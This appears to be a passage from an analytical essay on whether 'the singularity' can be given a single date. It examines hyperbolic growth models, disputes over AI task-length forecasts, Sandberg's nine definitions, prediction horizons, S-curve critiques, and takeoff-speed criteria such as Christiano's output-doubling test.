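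Diverting some AI labour to other purposes has a similar effect only if the diverted share keeps rising, because a constant share just delays the date at which the growth curve reaches infinity. Growth becomes exponential if society diverts 47% of AI labour when AI is ten times as capable as today, 85% when it is a thousand times as capable, and a still larger share as capability increases further.

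Li and colleagues stress that these dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The size of an "improvement" has no clear counterpart in real data, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and training data.

### Hyperbolas fitted to AI data

The best-known dispute over a hyperbola in AI concerns METR's task lengths. The timelines forecast that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published with *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes d, infinitely many take

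d / 0.10 = 10d

If the first doubling takes 89 days, METR's figure, and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity (its pole) in 890 days, or 2.4 years. The pole would be 4.9 years away if each doubling took 5% less time, and 1.2 years away if each took 20% less.

The physicist who writes as titotal criticised this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objecting that the forecasters had chosen the 10% by judgement instead of estimating it from data. Titotal also objected that the forecast hardly depends on the length of task AI can now complete, which is the capability METR measures. The curve reaches infinity on the same date whether that length is an hour or a second.

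The forecasters had a conceptual reason for expecting a pole. An AI that could do tasks of any length at least as well as people would have an infinite task length, so if such an AI arrives at some finite date, the curve must go to infinity by then. This is a good argument that task lengths could have a pole, but it does not give the date. Measuring how quickly the doubling time is shrinking depends on METR's long tasks, which are also its least reliable.

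A pole in task length, where the measure becomes infinite, would mean only that an AI had become perfectly reliable on the kind of work in METR's tests. Ord compares task length to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. The same change in success rate would be a rise to 100%. The AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power.

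Cam Pedersen's blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026) shows how weak data can produce a precise date. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures: scores on a knowledge test, tokens per dollar, the pace of major model releases, the share of code written with an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The result was a Tuesday in July 2034. But only the count of papers curved towards infinity at a particular date, and straight lines fitted the other four measures about as well as hyperbolas did. Two of those four, the test scores and the share of code, can't go to infinity because they can't exceed 100%. The date therefore came entirely from how often researchers wrote about a fashionable subject, and that can rise much faster than the abilities they are writing about.

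## Whether one definition of the singularity can cover every domain

A curve that goes to infinity is only one meaning of "the singularity". Sandberg found nine in the literature, and many writers use several at once. We can group them by what they depend on and ask whether each gives a single date for technology, the economy and society.

| Depends on | Sandberg's term | What it refers to | Dates it gives |
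|---|---|---|---|
| A growth curve | Accelerating change | Exponential or faster technological growth, with linked economic and social change | None |
| | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | None |
| | Inflexion point | Growth on an S-curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down | One per measure |
| | Infinite progress | Progress in some domain becomes infinite in a finite time | One per measure |
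| An event | Superintelligence | An intelligence beyond the human level arrives | One |
| | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | One |
| An observer | Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | One per observer and question |
| A change in how society works | Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation | One or several per society |
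| | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | One or several per system |

### Definitions based on a growth curve

Accelerating change alone gives no date for the singularity, because an exponential curve has no special point, as Tim Tyler argues in *The Singularity is Nonsense*. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's well-known date of 2045 combines a hardware trend with a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. If that guess is a thousand times too low, the date is ten years too early if the computation a dollar buys doubles every year, and twenty years too early if it doubles every two years.

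Self-improving technology has no clear starting date either, since machines have helped to design other machines for decades.

Defining the singularity as infinite progress does give it a date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) prefers this definition because it is mathematically less ambiguous than the others. But the quantity that goes to infinity in that paper can be GDP, technology or intelligence, and each could become infinite at a different time, or never. Few people think literally infinite progress is plausible. Sandberg names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose theory a collapsing universe reaches infinite information.

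*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an explosion as growth in which each 1% rise in the level of technology keeps raising its growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. The definition doesn't mention infinity, but in the paper's model it is met exactly when there is a pole. Kurzweil's curve, x = e^(ct²), accelerates forever but doesn't meet the definition, because the effect of each 1% rise in x shrinks towards zero. Such a rise increases the growth rate by about 0.11% when x is 100 but by only 0.036% when x is a million.

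Inflexion points differ widely between domains. Sandberg cites one model in which physics reached its inflexion point in 1925 and another in which world population did so in 2000. For the social changes measured earlier, the same definition picks out the midpoint, which was around 1917 for American accident compensation laws and in the 1990s for approval of interracial marriage. These dates also depend on the scale, since a logistic curve plotted in log-odds is a straight line and has no inflexion point.

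### Definitions based on an event

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

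An event of this kind has a single date only if people agree on a threshold. Under Good's definition, the date depends on which intellectual activity machines master last. Tyler objects that human abilities vary widely and that machines are far ahead in some skills and far behind in others, so they will overtake people gradually. Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion could also have different dates, because an AI that was exceptional only at AI research might start an explosion long before any machine met Good's definition.

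Researchers dispute whether an explosion would happen at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea rests on growth assumptions with too little support. *Rebooting the singularity* replies that a weaker version of the hypothesis has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

Even a model that gives an exact date for the singularity may cover only one field. A 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff counts from the point when AI gets close to human ability. Money then buys AI researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. If the first year's spending adds as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, capacity becomes infinite in about four and a half years. This takes 11 years if the spending adds a tenth as much, and about 21 years if it adds a hundredth. As Sandberg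 notes, the model describes one research community rather than technology in general.

Sandberg also distinguishes local singularities, which happen to one system or small group, from global ones, which happen to the whole economy, and fast singularities from slow ones. In conference slides, Vinge (2005) contrasted a "hard takeoff", perhaps lasting less than 100 hours, with a "soft" one that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. A single date for everyone makes sense only if the transition is both global and fast. A local transition may have a date in a laboratory that has little relevance to a court or a farm, and a slow one needs at least two dates, for its beginning and its end.

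### The prediction horizon of two forecasters

Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors were the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their extrapolations soon led to things they could not imagine. How far away such a wall is depends on who is looking and at what. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn, and a small uncertainty about the starting point can grow exponentially. If the error grows at rate λ, then

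horizon = ln(largest useful error / present error) / λ

Suppose one forecaster predicts chip prices and another predicts how many countries will allow a certain kind of divorce. Both start with an error of 1% and consider a forecast useless once the error passes 16%, which is four doublings. If the error doubles every year for chip prices and every ten years for divorce law, the first forecaster can make useful predictions four years ahead and the second forty. Halving the starting error adds one year to the chip forecast and ten to the divorce forecast.

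These horizons also move forward as time passes, so nobody ever reaches them. In 2026 the chip forecaster can predict as far as 2030, and in 2027 as far as 2031.

Vinge's wall is different because it stands at a fixed date, the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If that happened in 2032 and made everything unpredictable, it would not change how far ahead the chip forecaster could predict in 2026, but it would cut the family-law forecaster's range from forty years to six. The same event would therefore shorten forecasts much more in a slow domain. The usual reason for expecting such a wall, given on LessWrong, is that predicting an agent takes at least as much intelligence as the agent has. This is too strong, since a beginner who cannot predict a chess champion's moves can still predict who will win. Parliaments and courts might also keep their procedures for years after 2032, which would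 leave some of family law predictable.

Slow change can still be hard to predict. A forecaster in 1960 who expected American law on interracial marriage to follow public opinion would have predicted nationwide legalization about thirty years too late.

### Definitions based on how society works

Sandberg's biological examples of a phase transition include single cells joining into larger organisms under common control. Some theorists expect people and machines to combine into a global "superorganism" in a similar way. Sandberg points out that such a transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts, so it has no date to check. The idea of a phase transition also allows for several singularities, and Hanson's farming and industrial growth modes would count as two that have already happened.

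The complexity disaster can repeat too. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which wealth and innovation grow faster than population, in proportion to population raised to a power β above 1. A growing city then runs into limits on its resources and collapses unless it innovates, after which the cycle begins again. The time between these crises is proportional to

1 / X^(β − 1)

where X is the city's size at the start of a cycle. If β is 1.2, a city ten times as large has 37% less time before the next crisis. Each city has its own series of dates, and they line up only if the cities depend closely on each other.

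### Overtaking without acceleration

A dramatic change can occur even if nothing accelerates, as in Sandberg's "linear takeover" of people by machines. If people score 100 on some scale and machines start at 40 and gain 5 points every year, machines match people after 12 years without their progress ever speeding up.

In an economy, overtaking can make total growth accelerate even if each part grows at a constant rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes an example in which AI can do any work that people do and its output triples every year. Here human output stays at 1:

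| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 | – |
| 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI matches people in year 4, and total growth reaches 100% one year later. The year 4 date applies only to the two quantities compared. Machines could overtake people in software many years before they do in nursing, and laws and moral attitudes have no comparable crossing point.

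### The case for a single singularity

The best reason to expect one date for everything comes from Good and Vinge, who argue that intelligence causes change in all three domains. People invent the machines, run the firms and write the laws. Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds faster than ours could speed up every kind of human activity in the same way. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) gives a recent version of the argument, in which AI advances science and technology on its own. The paper treats infinite acceleration as only an idealisation.

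*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) holds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century already fit a single definition with three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. That definition would exclude several of Sandberg's meanings, such as the inflexion point. The three features also need not appear together. Superintelligence could arrive in one year, economic growth could accelerate in the following decade, and institutions could change without any discontinuity.

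A common cause makes it likely that the same event will affect every domain, but not that the domains will change equally fast or at the same time. Vinge had little evidence that culture was already speeding up. He thought ideas that had once taken decades to enter the culture now took about eighteen months, but admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. He also expected that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb it. This implies that technology can run far ahead of society, at least while people are in charge. The argument for one date is therefore strongest if superintelligent systems take over decisions as well as research.

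### The case against

If people keep making the decisions, some domains will probably respond more than others. Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the AI company and society's ability to respond.

Politics may change before the economy does. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo points out that European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter replied that Britain's population was already growing by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14% in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. Still, people in the conquered countries lost control of their future long before growth in world output became unusual.

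The physicist Theodore Modis rejects runaway acceleration. He collected major milestones in the history of the universe and found that their pace best fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, with the present near the midpoint. Kurzweil plotted the same data and saw continuing acceleration. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2013) argued that the exponential pattern would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. If change follows an S-curve instead, the baby-boom generation will have seen more of it than any other. To the objection that a new S-curve can begin where an old one ends, Modis (2011) answered in *There will be no singularity* that slow periods separate such curves.

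In a later update, Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that none of the milestones the exponential trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic trend predicted the next one around 2033. But deciding what counts as a milestone takes judgment, and some people might include the iPhone, released in 2007, or the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The trend Modis rejected is also steeper than ordinary exponential growth. Its gaps shrink from seven years to three, and if they kept shrinking in the same ratio, all the remaining milestones would occur by about 2020. The lack of milestones is good evidence against that pattern, but it doesn't show that change is slowing down.

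Modis's method works best for measures with a known ceiling, and nobody knows the ceiling for change in general. The method can fail even when the ceiling is known. Fisher and Severini report that he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States, use has reached about 92%.

Tyler would replace the word "singularity" with Good's "intelligence explosion" because "singularity" suggests that something becomes infinite or happens only once. One participant in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* likewise says to stop using the word if nothing goes to infinity. Vinge fairly answers in his 2005 slides that a mathematical singularity can be any point where a curve loses some regularity, such as a sharp corner. But that definition is too broad, since the corner in OpenAI's perplexity record in early 2026 would qualify.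 "Intelligence explosion" is clearer for AI, though it does not cover changes in the economy or society.

### Possible substitutes

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, without relying on a theory of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if output doubles within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, output should double in eight years before it doubles in two. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, far above today's 3%.

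In the example where AI output triples every year, the takeoff only just counts as slow. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output rises 2.2-fold in the four years before it first doubles in a single year. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would rise by only about a quarter in the corresponding four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both based on very rough figures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had not doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without having doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period.

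Christiano's definition is public and precise, and it includes part of the economy's response to AI. But it gives the order of events, not their dates, and nobody can apply it until output has doubled in a single year. It also leaves out politics and law. Kokotajlo argues that the most important point is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which could come years before or after output accelerates.

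Thresholds of AI ability could give earlier warning. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Its author, Tom Davidson, gave a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. However, AI may be able to do a task without being used for it, and reaching the first threshold may have little effect on output. If tasks are strong complements, perfectly automating 20% of them raises output by at most 25%, while automating 90% could raise it tenfold.

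Another option is to give each domain its own date. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but suggests that parallelization constraints make the timing harder to forecast. A forum post with the same title notes that these constraints do not apply to an "economic singularity", in which robots take over physical work and make resources cheaper. The economic date could therefore come first.

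If each domain has its own date for the singularity, evidence can show the order in which they reach it. The economy's date could be when growth reaches Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year. Society has no obvious equivalent, because the share of people who hold an attitude cannot keep growing for ever and laws change one at a time. Separate dates also don't show how the domains affect each other.

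Fisher and Severini's 2025 definition does allow for slow domains. They compare the growth of bottlenecks, B, with the growth of innovations, I, and count an innovation only once people have put it to use and it has spread:

| Condition | Fisher and Severini's term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B > I | Stagnation | Each innovation takes more time and effort than the last |
| B = I | Steady state | New ideas keep pace with new obstacles |
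| B < I | Singularity | Each innovation makes the next one easier |

They assume that bottlenecks and innovations increase with the general level of technology, and that both become harder to deal with as it rises. A study they cite suggests that research productivity may be halving every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady.

Under this definition, a planning office or an untrained workforce can prevent a singularity as surely as a hard scientific problem can. But the definition describes a condition that could begin, end and return, so the Industrial Revolution might qualify too. Bottlenecks and innovations also have no common unit. Counting them would not be enough to compare them, because one refused permit for a power line can hold up thousands of improvements in the computers that need the electricity.
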